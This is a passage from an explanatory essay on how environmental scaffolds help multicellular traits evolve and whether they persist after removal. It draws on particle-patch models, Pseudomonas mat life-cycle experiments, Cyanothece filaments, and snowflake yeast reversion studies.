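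The wait is shorter if one of the intermediate types does well in one of the phases, which Esser and Kraut call a "pit stop". That type multiplies briefly before it declines, and its larger numbers give the next mutation more chances to occur. Recurring good periods can therefore help a population cross a valley even if each is too short for the whole population to cross. In the two models of scaffolding, by contrast, most of the population crosses during a single long period.

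### Particles that respond to company

The model of Doulcier and colleagues has a fixed number of patches, each with *R* units of food. Each time a particle consumes a unit, it either duplicates with probability *p* or leaves as a propagule with probability 1 − *p*. A propagule founds a new collective if it finds an empty patch and otherwise dies. When a patch runs out of food, the particles still on it die and the food returns to *R*. Unlike in the earlier patch model, collectives do not all disperse at the same time. A collective's success depends on ρ, the average number of propagules it produces before it ends, and a population can survive only if ρ is greater than 1.

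In the first version, each particle inherits a fixed *p*. If *p* is 0, particles move from patch to patch without ever multiplying, and ρ is exactly 1. If *p* is 1, they never leave, and ρ is 0. The best value lies in between, and a rough calculation for large patches shows why there is only one. A new collective avoids losing all its particles early on with probability (2*p* − 1)/*p*. After that, a share 1 − *p* of the food units produce a propagule, so

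ρ ≈ R(1 − p)(2p − 1)/p

This has a single maximum, at *p* = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The best value is lower in smaller patches, because there is less food to build up numbers. Evolution takes *p* from any viable starting point to the best value for the current patch size. If *R* changes, *p* moves to the new best value, and it returns to the old one if *R* changes back, so the population retains nothing from its time under the scaffold.

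In the second version, particles can sense whether they have company. The inherited trait is now θ, and

p = θ if the particle is alone

p = 1 − θ if other particles are present

At θ = 0.5 company makes no difference. At θ = 1, which Doulcier and colleagues call perfect coordination, a lone particle always duplicates and a particle in company always leaves. The collective alternates between one particle and two, and it produces one propagule for every two units of food. That gives *R*/2 propagules, the most that any rule can achieve in this model. Working through the rules gives roughly these averages:

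| Value of θ | Propagules per collective, R = 20 | Propagules per collective, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.66 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |

In small patches, more coordination always produces more propagules, so θ rises to 1. In large patches there are two peaks, so a population that starts with θ below about 0.66 evolves to about 0.41, where particles are slightly less likely to leave when others are present, and one that starts above 0.66 evolves to 1.

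The valley occurs because collectives abandon their food. At θ = 0.41, particles in a group duplicate more often than they leave. Most collectives fail within a few steps, but those that survive grow large and usually eat all the food. At θ = 0.66, particles in a group leave about twice as often as they duplicate, so the collective keeps shrinking to a single particle, which then has a 34 percent chance of leaving. On average, the collective eats only nine units of food before the last particle leaves. This leaves most of a 100-unit patch uneaten but much less of a 20-unit patch, where a large group would have had little to eat. At θ = 1, the last particle never leaves. According to Doulcier and colleagues, the valley disappears when *R* falls below about 39.

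### How long the scaffold has to last

Doulcier and colleagues used small patches as the scaffold. Their simulated populations began with θ = 0.5 in patches of 100 units and evolved toward 0.41. The patches then shrank to 20 units for a limited time, during which θ rose. Afterwards, the patches returned to 100 units.

The outcome after removal depended on how far θ had risen. Populations that had passed the valley at 0.66 continued to 1 and stayed there. Those that had not could fall back to 0.41, even though the small patches had favoured coordination throughout. Because mutations arise at random times, scaffolds of intermediate length succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The population's average θ does not fully predict the outcome either, because a population with an average near 0.66 contains particles on both sides of the valley.

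From this, Doulcier and colleagues derive three conditions for a scaffold to produce a trait that then becomes endogenized:

1. In the original environment, both the old and the new value of the trait are evolutionarily stable. In patches of 100 units, these values are 0.41 and 1.
2. In the scaffolding environment, the old value is unstable. In patches of 20 units, selection pushes θ up from 0.41.
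3. When the scaffold ends, the population is in the new value's basin of attraction, as it exists in the original environment. Here this means that θ has passed 0.66.

A longer scaffold can help meet only the third condition. The version with a fixed *p* fails the first condition because each patch size has only one stable value.

These conditions aren't specific to collectives, and a model of flowering plants has the same structure. Acoca-Pidolle's *Irreversible evolution of plant mating system easily triggered by pollinator declines* scores flowers from 0 (small and self-pollinating) to 1 (large and dependent on insects). When pollinators become scarce, selection favours smaller flowers. If insects choose flowers by their actual size, there can be a tipping point beyond which flowers keep getting smaller even after pollinators have fully recovered. In one example, where inbreeding reduces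 the value of self-fertilized seeds by a fifth, the equations give a tipping point at an average flower score of about 0.61.

If insects instead choose the largest flowers in the population, whatever their size, the tipping point disappears and the decline always reverses when the pollinators recover. The largest flowers get visits even in a population of small ones, so selection can start to increase flower size again from any point. This qualifies the three conditions, because the second stable state must also stay where it is as the population evolves. That is easiest if success depends on a trait's own value rather than on how it compares with the neighbours'. Success does depend on the trait's own value in the model of Doulcier and colleagues, where θ itself affects the number of propagules.

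### The Goldilocks zone

A scaffold can also be limited to certain places instead of a certain period. Doulcier and colleagues simulated 980 patches arranged by the amount of food they held, from 2 units to 100, with ten patches for each amount. Particles could move only between patches with the same or neighbouring amounts. The simulation began with uncoordinated particles (θ = 0.5) in the richest patches.

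The particles soon spread to every patch that could support them, though the poorest patches stayed empty most of the time. In patches with more than 39 units, θ evolved toward 0.41, and in those with fewer it evolved toward 1. Coordinated particles then migrated back up the gradient and displaced the others, even in rich patches where coordination could not have evolved. They could do this because they arrived with θ already close to 1 and so did not have to pass through the valley. In a patch of 100 units, they produced 50 propagules, while the residents produced 8 or 9.

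Doulcier and colleagues call the range of suitable patches a *Goldilocks zone*. These patches are small enough to favour coordination, but not so small that the population dies out. Conditions suitable for scaffolding seem to be uncommon in nature, but a rare zone could still matter a great deal because the trait only has to evolve there once. The trait would then need a route to the rest of the environment and the ability to compete there. Doulcier and colleagues conjecture that the tiny pores in the iron-sulphide deposits of hydrothermal vents, one proposed site for the origin of cells, might have been such a zone.

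### Slow growth after the barriers are gone

Bourrat's model is closer to the earlier patch model, in which slow growth spread because cells could disperse only at fixed times. It has a grid of 200 patches, and each cell has a growth rate between 0 and 2, which a mutation raises or lowers by 0.02. The gene that sets growth rate also affects movement. Fast-growing cells often leave for a neighbouring patch after dividing, while slow-growing cells tend to stay and are better at keeping newcomers out. Bourrat suggests that a glue could link these traits, since it would take resources to make, would hold cells in place and might block newcomers.

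Two numbers define each setting. If a patch comes to hold more than *S* cells, they exhaust its food and all die. Every *T* generations, ordinary reproduction pauses, and one cell from each patch may found a collective on a neighbouring patch, but only if its growth rate is below 0.5. Bourrat compares this cell to a germ cell. With eight values of *T*, from 3 to 10, and nine of *S*, from 4 to 20, there were 72 settings. Bourrat ran each of them for 30,000 cell generations under three regimes:

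| Regime | When cells can move between patches | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | Whenever they divide, and every *T* generations | Close to 2 in every setting |
| Scaffold | Only every *T* generations | Below 0.3 in most settings |
| Reverted | Scaffold for 1,500 generations, then no scaffold | Below 0.5 or back near 2, depending on *T* and *S* |

In a few settings the population died out because *T* was long and *S* small, so the cells exhausted their patches before they could found new ones.

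The third regime tests for endogenization. Slow growth persisted when *T* was fairly short and *S* fairly small. Slow cells then got frequent chances to found new collectives, while faster growth soon destroyed the patch, so the descendants of slow cells did better in the long run. When *T* or *S* was large, these chances came less often or overgrowth did less harm, and fast growth returned. This reversion could be slow. With *S* = 12, populations at *T* = 10 reverted before the simulation ended, but those at *T* = 9 were still reverting.

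The scaffold spread a trait that a few cells already had. The initial growth rates followed a bell curve centred on 1 (standard deviation 0.25), so on average four or five of the 200 founding cells grew slowly enough to produce the special propagules. Without a scaffold, these few never took over. After 1,500 generations under the scaffold, which restricted movement, nearly the whole population was slow, and in some settings it could then stay slow without the scaffold.

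However, the growth rate rose after the scaffold was removed, from below 0.3 to just under 0.5. It stopped there because faster-growing cells cannot found collectives by the second route. Much of the result therefore depends on this sharp cutoff, which Bourrat built into the model as an assumption. If the ability to found collectives declined gradually with growth rate, the barrier to faster growth might be weaker. Bourrat calls the analysis preliminary and recommends checking it with analytical methods or more sophisticated simulations.

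### What each model leaves in place

Neither model removes everything the environment supplied. Both keep the separate patches, and Doulcier and colleagues also keep the rule that propagules can settle only in empty ones. In Bourrat's model, the cells' own tendency to stay put replaces the barrier between patches, but a periodic change in the environment still gives slow cells a special chance to disperse. If that change stopped too, slow cells would lose the advantage that keeps them from reverting.

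The models also differ in how they respond to large mutations. Bourrat's slow-growing cells persist only because returning to the maximum growth rate takes many small mutations. A cell with a growth rate of 0.5 is 75 mutations away from the maximum, and the first ones already put its descendants at a disadvantage. Bourrat suggests that collectives would need some form of policing against a mutant that made the whole change at once, but the model does not include policing.

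In the model of Doulcier and colleagues, coordination is the higher of the two peaks. A mutant that jumped from θ = 1 back to 0.41 would found collectives with about a sixth of the usual number of propagules, so it should not spread through the population. It would still do well on its own patch, because it stays and duplicates more often than not, while its coordinated neighbour leaves as soon as another individual is present. This local success does not spread only because the environment limits each patch to one founder. Doulcier and colleagues acknowledge that migration into occupied patches could make both scaffolding and endogenization harder.

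Group size is a more serious limitation. A perfectly coordinated collective never has more than two particles, because the trait that survives is a rule for leaving other particles. This limit partly reflects the model's assumptions that particles sense each other perfectly, respond without delay and never die while food remains, so larger groups have no advantage. When Doulcier and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions, collectives reached an average maximum of about four particles, but the hysteresis tended to disappear in larger groups. The model therefore shows that a scaffolded trait can become stable, but not that this would happen in a collective of thousands of cells.

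Both models also follow only one trait, but a population that seems to be at a fitness peak may still be able to increase its fitness if another trait can change. *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity* simulated cells that could evolve both group living and specialized cell types in response to one physical stress. Populations could gain differentiated multicellularity and later lose it under constant selection, through beneficial mutations alone. A collective trait can therefore disappear because a fitter alternative evolves, even if the environment stays the same and no scaffold is removed.

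### Evidence from living cells

*Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity* reports that single-celled algae grown in a thickened liquid evolved into multicellular forms that could swim. These forms persisted for 70 generations after being returned to ordinary liquid, while large forms that could not swim disappeared. The experimenters think the large forms were probably a temporary response to stress. The swimming forms inherit their multicellularity, but 70 generations are too few to tell whether they are on a second peak or on a long, gentle slope back to single cells. Adding single-celled algae to the evolved population in ordinary liquid would be a stronger test.

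In both models, particles pass the trait to their descendants from the start, apart from occasional mutations. *Forging an evolutionary individual from separate replicators* (2026) describes a case in which reliable inheritance had to evolve. The experimenters gave yeast cells two plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves. One carried a gene for a red fluorescent protein and the other for a green one, so a cell with both looked yellow. Without selection for yellow cells, the yellow colour quickly disappeared. With selection it persisted, but at first the offspring seldom resembled their parents.

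Over 70 cycles of selection, yellow cells came to reliably produce yellow offspring. The red and green plasmids had recombined with each other and with a plasmid that yeast naturally carries, forming a single ring that copied itself as a unit. The ring was stable only in cells with mutations that disabled Flp1, an enzyme that rearranges DNA. Descendants could no longer inherit red without green, which closed one route to reversion. The barrier was the physical connection between the plasmids, rather than a valley in growth rates. Yellow could still disappear after selection stopped if cells without the combined ring grew faster.

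## Bacterial mats that evolve their own life cycle

In the laboratory version of the reed pond, a glass vial of still broth replaces each reed. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* soon uses up the oxygen in the vial, except near the surface. The ancestral cells live singly. Biologists call them *smooth*, after the look of their colonies. Some mutations make a cell produce too much cellulose, a sticky polymer. Its daughter cells then stay attached after each division and spread across the surface as a mat. Biologists call these mutants *wrinkly*, again after their colonies. Many different mutations can have this effect, because the bacterium has 39 genes for enzymes that make the signal to produce cellulose.

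Rainey and Rainey (2003) found in *Evolution of cooperation and conflict in experimental bacterial populations* that the mats do not last. Further mutations turn cellulose production off again, and the resulting smooth cells are cheats, which multiply until the mat collapses. Rainey and Kerr (2010) proposed in *Cheats as first propagules* that these cheats could also be the mat's propagules. A smooth cell can leave the mat, and if one of its descendants mutates back to the wrinkly form, a new mat grows.

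### A life cycle run by experimenters

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, turned this proposal into a schedule. Each generation spent nine days in the vials:

1. A single wrinkly colony founded a vial, and its mat grew for six days.
2. The experimenters checked that the mat was intact, shook the vial, spread a tiny sample on agar and looked for smooth colonies.
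3. They pooled the smooth colonies and grew them in a fresh vial for three days.
4. They spread another sample and picked one colony of the most common wrinkly type to found the next mat.

A line of descent ended if its mat had collapsed or if a sample lacked the cell type needed next. In a first trial, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats did not produce enough smooth cells in time. The first sample was only 25 billionths of a millilitre, so smooth cells had to be common to be reliably included. If a vial held, say, four billion cells per millilitre, the sample would contain about 100 cells. If 1 percent of the vial's cells were smooth, the sample would contain none of them 37 percent of the time, and the line would end even though the vial held more than 200 million smooth cells.

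In the main experiment, Hammerschmidt and colleagues divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight and replaced each failed line with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. They made about five replacements per population in each of the ten generations. A second regime was identical except that wrinkly cells founded both phases, so the experimenters purged the smooth cells every time. Mats in this regime reproduced roughly as if by breaking into pieces.

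| Change after ten generations | Smooth cells as propagules | Smooth cells purged |
|---|---|---|
| New mats founded, in competition with a marked strain | More | More |
| Cells per vial after six days | Fewer | More |
| Production of smooth cells | More reliable and earlier | Less reliable and later |

Purging therefore improved the mats only by improving their cells. When smooth cells served as propagules, the lines improved even though their mats held fewer cells and the smooth cells grew no faster than before. The rate at which cells changed type had increased. The lines had also adapted to the transfer schedule. When the experimenters doubled the length of both phases, the next cell type was most reliably present on day six, the usual day of transfer.

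### A switch that depends on copying errors

The most successful line, number 17, had evolved a genetic switch. By the eleventh generation its genome carried 53 mutations, whereas one mutation per change of type would have produced about 21. The excess came from a single altered letter in *mutS*, a gene that cells need to repair errors in newly copied DNA. Cells tend to add or drop a letter when they copy a run of identical letters, and without a working *mutS* many of these errors go uncorrected.

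One such run, of seven Gs, is in *wspR*, a gene for one of the enzymes that make the cellulose signal. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so adding an eighth G makes them misread the rest of the gene and disables the enzyme. This turns a wrinkly cell smooth, and another slip can turn it back. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this by restoring the normal *mutS*. The line then changed type more slowly and less reliably, and with one exception it no longer used the run of Gs. When cycles were shortened to 24 hours, lines with the switch kept going, while those with the restored gene died out before completing one generation.

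The switch arose in only one of the 120 lines and spread through that line's population. It depended on earlier mutations, which had left the *wspR* enzyme permanently active and closed off other routes to the wrinkly form. Ordinary mutations tend to close such routes because a cell that has lost a large piece of a gene can't easily get it back, but a slip in a run of Gs is reversible, so a line can use it repeatedly.

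Cells change type at random, regardless of the state of the mat or the experiment's schedule. A high error rate makes it likely that both types are present whenever the experimenters check. The switch also works outside the vials. On agar, wrinkly colonies of the evolved lines were surrounded by zones of smooth cells. As with Waddington's flies, this shows that the trait can develop in other conditions, but not that a population would keep it there.

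### Cell fitness and mat fitness

Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the fitness of the lines had become decoupled from the fitness of their cells. *Fitness decoupling*, a term associated with the biologist Richard Michod, means that during a transition a group's success stops depending on how well its members reproduce. If this had happened in ten generations, it would be a striking sign that the mats were becoming individuals.

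Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, argue that cell and group fitness cannot come apart in this way. The experimenters had counted new mats over a whole generation, but cells only until day six. Over the same period and the same events, the two growth rates have to agree. Suppose that groups come in *N* sizes, with *c*ⱼ groups of size class *j* and *k*ⱼ cells in each. The total number of cells is

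n = k₁c₁ + k₂c₂ + … + k_N c_N

Once the proportions of group sizes stop changing, the number of groups in each size class grows by the same factor λ per time step, and so does *n*. Groups and cells therefore have the same long-run growth rate, ln λ. A line whose mats hold half as many cells has a lower cell count on day six, but if it founds new mats faster than its rivals, its cells also increase faster over the generations. The growth rates of groups and cells could differ only if groups kept getting larger without limit.

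Some defenders of decoupling instead use "cell fitness" to mean how well the cells would do if they lived alone. Bourrat and colleagues accept that this comparison is informative, because it can reveal a trade-off between traits that suit solitary life and traits that suit group life. But they object to the idea that fitness is transferred from the cells to the group, because a cell's hypothetical success alone is not a quantity that can be transferred. Bourrat's co-authors include Hammerschmidt, Rose and Rainey, who made the original claim.

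Bourrat and colleagues propose *trade-off breaking*, rather than decoupling, as a sign of a transition. In cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme that cells use to capture nitrogen from the air. Some single-celled species therefore photosynthesize by day and capture nitrogen at night, while some species that live in filaments do both at once, in different cells. In Bourrat and colleagues' model, most mutations that help a group survive also slow its growth, with a correlation of −0.9 between the two effects. The population first evolves quickly along this trade-off, then more slowly breaks it through rare mutations that improve both traits.

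Most of the evolved *Pseudomonas* lines seem to be in the first phase, because they persisted better but had fewer cells. Two of the fourteen lines persisted better without having fewer cells, and Bourrat and colleagues suggest that these had begun to break the trade-off, though two lines are weak evidence. If switching reduces cells' growth, selection within the vials should remove it once the scaffold is gone and selection among lines stops. Switching would be more likely to last in a line where it no longer reduced growth. However, a high cell count doesn't show that switching cells would compete well against non-switching cells in the same vial, which is the comparison needed to settle the question.

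### Mixing the propagules

The replacement rule worked on whole lines because the experimenters kept the lines separate. In *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and Rainey (2018; journal version 2020) compared the original regime with one in which they pooled the smooth cells from all surviving mats in a population and used the mixture to start the second phase in all eight vials. In both regimes, a single wrinkly colony founded each new mat.

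After ten generations of mixing, the number of cells had risen, but the lines had not become measurably better at founding mats. Cells changed type more readily than their ancestors did, though the increase was much smaller than without mixing. Rose and colleagues explain this by a trade-off among the ancestral mats, where those with more wrinkly cells were less likely to produce smooth ones (correlation −0.71). In a mixed vial, wrinkly cells from different lines compete directly and the most numerous kind founds the next mat, so selection favours producing more wrinkly cells over switching type readily.

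Pooling did no such harm in the patch model of Black and colleagues, where slow growth spread even though cells from all patches went into one pool. The outcomes differed because each cell in the model landed alone on fresh food after pooling, whereas Rose and colleagues' smooth cells landed together and had to compete before one colony was chosen. A single founder is therefore not enough to protect a collective trait if competition to become the founder favors a different trait.

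Rose and colleagues conjecture that mats could eventually withstand mixing if they first evolved without it for long enough to acquire features such as a boundary around the group. They did not test this. Their mixed lines started from ancestral bacteria, so the experiment shows how a weaker scaffold affects the origin of the trait, but not how it affects a trait that has already evolved.

### Ten further generations

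In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) took line 17 through ten more generations. They compared it with a control that was genetically identical except for a restored *mutS*, which removed the switch. They grew 48 lines of each version in standard vials and 48 in vials about twice as wide, where mats are harder to sustain. In the first generation, 40 of the 96 mats in the wide vials collapsed, compared with 3 of the 96 in the standard vials.

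In standard vials, lines with the switch seldom died, and half of the founding lines survived to the end. Lines without it died often and showed no overall improvement. In some populations, all eight lines died at the same time after several successful generations, probably because they had run out of mutations that could change their type.

In the large vials, the lines without the switch narrowly avoided extinction. One of them acquired a mutation in *mutL*, another gene in the same repair system, in the second generation. Its descendants occupied every surviving line by the tenth generation, and Doulcier and colleagues estimate that all the lines in this treatment would otherwise have died out by the third. When they reversed the mutation, most of the advantage disappeared, mainly because smooth cells no longer turned wrinkly so readily. A mutation-based switch had evolved a second time,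 though not entirely from scratch, because the control still carried the other mutations that line 17 had accumulated.

The lines that had the switch from the beginning and stayed in standard vials are the most relevant to persistence. After the third generation, their mats collapsed more often and their cells changed type less reliably. Doulcier and colleagues think the switch's success was probably the cause. So few lines died that there was hardly any selection among lines, while selection within the vials continued and eroded traits that only benefited the line. Damage from mutations may have added to the decline, since these lines gained about 13 mutations per generation, compared with one in lines without the switch. Doulcier and colleagues expect the decline to level off, because selection among lines resumes once lines start to fail again.

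The trait deteriorated because the replacement rule seldom came into use, even though the rule, the vials and the schedule were all still in place. This suggests that the switch would fare worse if the rule were abolished, because failures could no longer restore selection.

### A mutation rate 10,000 times higher

The *mutS* switch raises the mutation rate across the whole genome, which is a crude way to change one gene. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) required four populations of eight lines to alternate between making cellulose and not making it, again replacing lines that failed. One population died out, and two evolved high mutation rates throughout the genome. The fourth, which went through 80 changes of type over 720 days in the vials, evolved a more precise switch, a high mutation rate in one gene.

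This gene, *pflu0185*, encodes an enzyme that breaks down the cellulose signal. Near its beginning is the seven-letter sequence GGTGCCC. The cell reads the gene three letters at a time, so a second copy of this sequence disrupts the reading of the rest of the gene. The signal then builds up, and the cell makes cellulose. Losing the extra copy, or gaining two more, makes the gene readable again. Repeated sequences are prone to slips that add or remove copies, so each additional copy makes the next change more likely. With six copies, the rate of such mutations in this gene was more than 10,000 times the ancestral rate. As this mechanism spread, the share of lines that died at each change of type fell from 26 to 10 percent.

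Earlier mutations had alternately damaged the enzyme and compensated for the damage by making cells read the gene more often, until they read it 30 times as often as the ancestor did. Each mutation spread because it gave cells the form that was useful at that moment. Frequent reading also makes a gene more prone to copying errors, which made the first duplication more likely. Selection among cells and selection among lines therefore favoured the same steps, which avoids the usual objection that a trait with only future benefits will be lost before it becomes useful.

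However, the number of repeats a line kept depended on how strict the regime was. At first, every line that gained extra copies periodically went back to a single copy, because six days and a large population were enough to produce the required cells without an extreme mutation rate. Barnett and colleagues then cut the populations to a thirtieth of the size and allowed only 24 hours for each change. Under these conditions, lines that returned to a single copy died at the next step. After ten changes, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had sixteen.

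Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived and say that such strict selection on lineages is probably limited in the natural world. They see a parallel in disease-causing bacteria, which have similar repeats in genes that affect how the bacteria interact with a host. The host's immune system repeatedly eliminates lineages of these bacteria that cannot change.

### What the bacteria have taken over

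Across these experiments, the bacteria took over one part of the life cycle from chance, and none from the experimenters:

| Part of the life cycle | Source at the start | Source after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the mat together | Cellulose from the cells | Cellulose from the cells |
| Changing between wrinkly and smooth | Rare mutations in many genes | Frequent, reversible mutations, often in one gene |
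| Keeping mats apart | Glass vials | Glass vials |
| Moving propagules to fresh broth on time | Experimenters | Experimenters |
| Founding each mat from one colony | Experimenters | Experimenters |
| Replacing failed lines with successful ones | Experimenters | Experimenters |

The capacity to switch is internal in the sense that it is encoded in the genome and works without an external signal. It is unknown whether the capacity is endogenized, because no published experiment seems to have removed the imposed cycle from lines that evolved under it and then followed them. The tests with 24-hour cycles and doubled phases changed the timing, but the experimenters still made every transfer.

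A removal test could grow evolved switchers together with the same strains after *mutS* is restored, in connected vessels with a steady supply of food, and let the cells disperse by themselves. Some alternation might continue, because each cell type creates conditions that favour the other. Smooth cells use up the oxygen in the broth, which favours cells that can form a mat, and smooth cells can then live in the mat by exploiting the cells that form it. In shaken broth, where oxygen reaches every cell, wrinkly cells would have little advantage, and a switch that kept producing them would probably be harmful.

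The protocol also limits what can become internal. Doulcier and colleagues point out that animals and plants change cell types by regulating genes rather than mutating them, and that such regulation is unlikely to evolve while experimenters identify propagules by colony shape. In *Evolution of developmental regulation in a simple multicellular life cycle*, Summers (2023) therefore designed a new life cycle experiment to explore whether regulation could evolve instead. According to Doulcier and colleagues, selecting propagules for their ability to disperse produces lines that change type by regulation.

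The bacterium can evolve a switch of this general kind. *Repeated Phenotypic Evolution by Different Genetic Routes in Pseudomonas fluorescens SBW25* (Gallie, Bertels and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 12 populations in which the experimenters always picked a colony that looked different from its immediate ancestor. After nine rounds, two populations contained cells that randomly turned production of a slimy capsule on and off. In each population, one mutation established the switch, and the cells needed no further mutations to use it. The capsules show that a random switch can operate without damaging the genome each time, although turning them on and off is not a life cycle.

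### A life cycle that needs a trigger

Biologists had classified the cyanobacterium *Cyanothece* sp. ATCC 51142, from the tidal shore of the US Gulf Coast, as single-celled. Tang, Pichugin and Hammerschmidt (2023), in *An environmentally induced multicellular life cycle of a unicellular cyanobacterium*, found that it forms filaments of 4 to 16 cells when both salt and crowding are low. Without added salt, a sparse culture started to form filaments within a day, consisted entirely of them after two days, and had returned to single cells by the fourth day. At the highest salt level they tested, all the cells stayed single.

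The cells themselves cause the filaments to break up. Cell-free liquid from crowded cultures broke up existing filaments within 24 hours and stopped single cells from forming new ones. Tang and colleagues compared 32 mathematical models with their data. In the best-fitting models, the links between cells broke suddenly once some substance passed a threshold. This suggests that the cells release a compound and respond to its concentration, although the loss of a particular nutrient could have the same effect.

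The *Cyanothece* cycle requires no new mutations, and nobody has to pick the propagules or replace failed lines. Every cell keeps the ability to form filaments, even in salty water where it never does so, at least over the length of a laboratory culture. But the groups last only while the water is suitable, so an observer who moved a culture from fresh to salty water would see them disappear and could mistake a plastic response for evolutionary reversion. The groups form again when fresh, uncrowded water returns. The evolved *Pseudomonas* lines switch without a trigger, but they may need continued selection to keep doing so.

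## Yeast, algae and social bacteria after selection for group living stops

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, usually grows as single cells. A cell buds off a daughter, enzymes cut the wall between the two, and the daughter drifts away. Experimenters can get the yeast to evolve clusters by using a routine called *settling selection*. Each day they let a culture stand for a few minutes, then move only the bottom of it to fresh food. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so they are more likely to be transferred. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* describes the routine as a way to select directly for size, not to imitate any particular condition in nature.

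The settling step is a more limited scaffold than the one used for the *Pseudomonas* mats. Experimenters only give larger clusters an advantage. They do not choose each cluster's founder or replace clusters that fail, because the clusters reproduce without help.

### How snowflake clusters form

In 2012 Ratcliff and colleagues applied settling selection to ten yeast populations founded from one single-celled strain. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano (2018), in *The Cost of Being Big*, report that all ten had evolved clusters after 60 days. This yeast, which grows in branching clusters, is called snowflake yeast. The settling step was probably necessary, because in *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity*, baker's yeast first formed clusters on day 19 of settling selection and never did so in the same period without it.

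A single mutation that disables the gene *ACE2* makes yeast grow in clusters. The gene switches on the enzymes that separate daughter cells from their mothers, so without it each daughter stays attached and produces daughters of its own. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that the crowded branches push against one another until a link snaps and a piece breaks off to form a new cluster. All the cells in a piece descend from one cell, so they are usually genetically identical apart from new mutations. In Clarke's terms this is a policing mechanism, and it comes from the shape of the cluster rather than from the experimenters.

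In 2018 Ratcliff's group began a much longer experiment with yeast that already lacked *ACE2*. During 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations, the five populations that could not use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that these clusters became up to 20,000 times larger. According to *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023), the cells became longer, which at first relieved the crowding and later let branches tangle. A tangled cluster stays together even after many of its links break. In populations that competed for scarce oxygen, cluster size increased only about sixfold.

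The yeast also doubled its genome, from two sets of chromosomes to four, within the first 50 days. Cells with four sets are larger and longer, so they form larger clusters. Such cells usually lose the extra chromosomes in laboratory cultures, but selection for size preserved them for the next 950 days. The doubled genome therefore seems to depend on that selection even after thousands of generations.

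### Ending an advantage or adding a cost

When experimenters stop selecting for size, large yeast clusters may lose their advantage, or the new conditions may penalize them. If clusters disappear under a penalty, we can't tell whether they would have disappeared without one. Experiments with an alga and with *Myxococcus*, a soil bacterium whose cells gather into mounds when they starve, have the same problem.

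| System | Support that ended | Conditions afterwards | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake yeast in liquid | Settling selection | Large clusters grow somewhat more slowly than single cells | 30 days | Smaller clusters, few single cells |
| Snowflake yeast on agar | Settling selection | Clusters compete poorly for food | 30 days | Mostly single cells |
| Naturally clumping yeast | None supplied by experimenters | Experimenters transfer only the top of the liquid | 28 days | Single cells |
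| Algae that evolved among predators | Predators | Separate cultures, without predators or single-celled rivals | 4 years | Still multicellular |
| *Myxococcus* | Starvation and solid surfaces | Shaken liquid with plentiful food | 1,000 generations | Most populations lost much of their social behaviour |

### Snowflake yeast in liquid and on agar

Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano tested snowflake strains from five of Ratcliff's populations. They grew three lines of each strain in shaken liquid and three on agar plates, and moved 0.5% of each culture to fresh medium every day. Neither treatment included a settling step.

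They also measured the cost of living in clusters by growing each strain together with its single-celled ancestor. The clusters' fitness was about 10 percent lower in liquid and about 20 percent lower on agar. In liquid, food reaches a single cell from every side, while cells deep inside a cluster have little food or space. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano illustrate this with a spherical cluster in which only the outer three layers of cells grow. For cells with a radius of 2.5 micrometres, these layers are 7.5 micrometres deep, so the growing share of a larger cluster with radius *R* is

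share = 1 − ((R − 7.5)/R)³

This gives 58 percent at a radius of 30 micrometres, 88 percent at 15 and 100 percent at 7.5. A large cluster therefore gains a lot by shrinking, but a small one gains almost nothing by breaking up into single cells.

On agar, cells stay where they divide, so the descendants of a single cell crowd one another much as the cells of a cluster do. Single cells and clusters grew at similar rates there but spread differently over a fresh plate. In a simulation of the plates, 25,000 single cells could land in up to 25,000 places, but the same number of cells in clusters of 146 landed in only about 170. The clusters then used up the food around them, while the single cells had more food each.

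In most of the agar lines, single cells were the majority after four days and dominated after 17. Single cells isolated at that point produced only single cells. Very small clusters survived all 30 days because selection against them was weak. In liquid, the clusters hardly changed for two weeks. After 30 days they were smaller, but single cells were still uncommon.

The measured fitness differences give a rough estimate of how fast a single-celled mutant could spread. With 200-fold daily dilution, the ratio of mutants to clusters would grow about 1.7-fold per day in liquid and 2.9-fold on agar. A mutant that began as one cell in ten million would reach half the population in about 30 days in liquid and about 15 on agar. The liquid experiment may therefore have ended just before such a mutant became common. But four days on agar is too short for a new mutant to take over, so many of the early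 single cells were probably present at the start.

The single cells need not have been mutants. *Stochastic phenotypic switching arises in response to directional selection* (Baselga-Cervera, Medina-Chávez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss of *ACE2* alone produces both large clusters and groups of one to a few cells. The small groups make up about half of the particles in a culture but less than 2 percent of its mass. When the experimenters repeatedly started cultures from colonies taken from the top of the tube, large clusters came back each time, though somewhat smaller than before. Counting small particles can therefore overstate reversion. The test on day 17 is more convincing because it checked what the single cells produced.

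The most informative result for the liquid treatment is unpublished. Ratcliff told Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano that clusters still dominated after 160 days in similar experiments. If living in a cluster had continued to reduce fitness by 10 percent, a single-celled mutant should have taken over long before then. The agar lines show that suitable mutations do arise. The most likely explanation is that the clusters shrank until single cells had little advantage. Clusters would then persist because selection against them is weak, not because they can resist a fitter invader.

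### Clusters as a side effect

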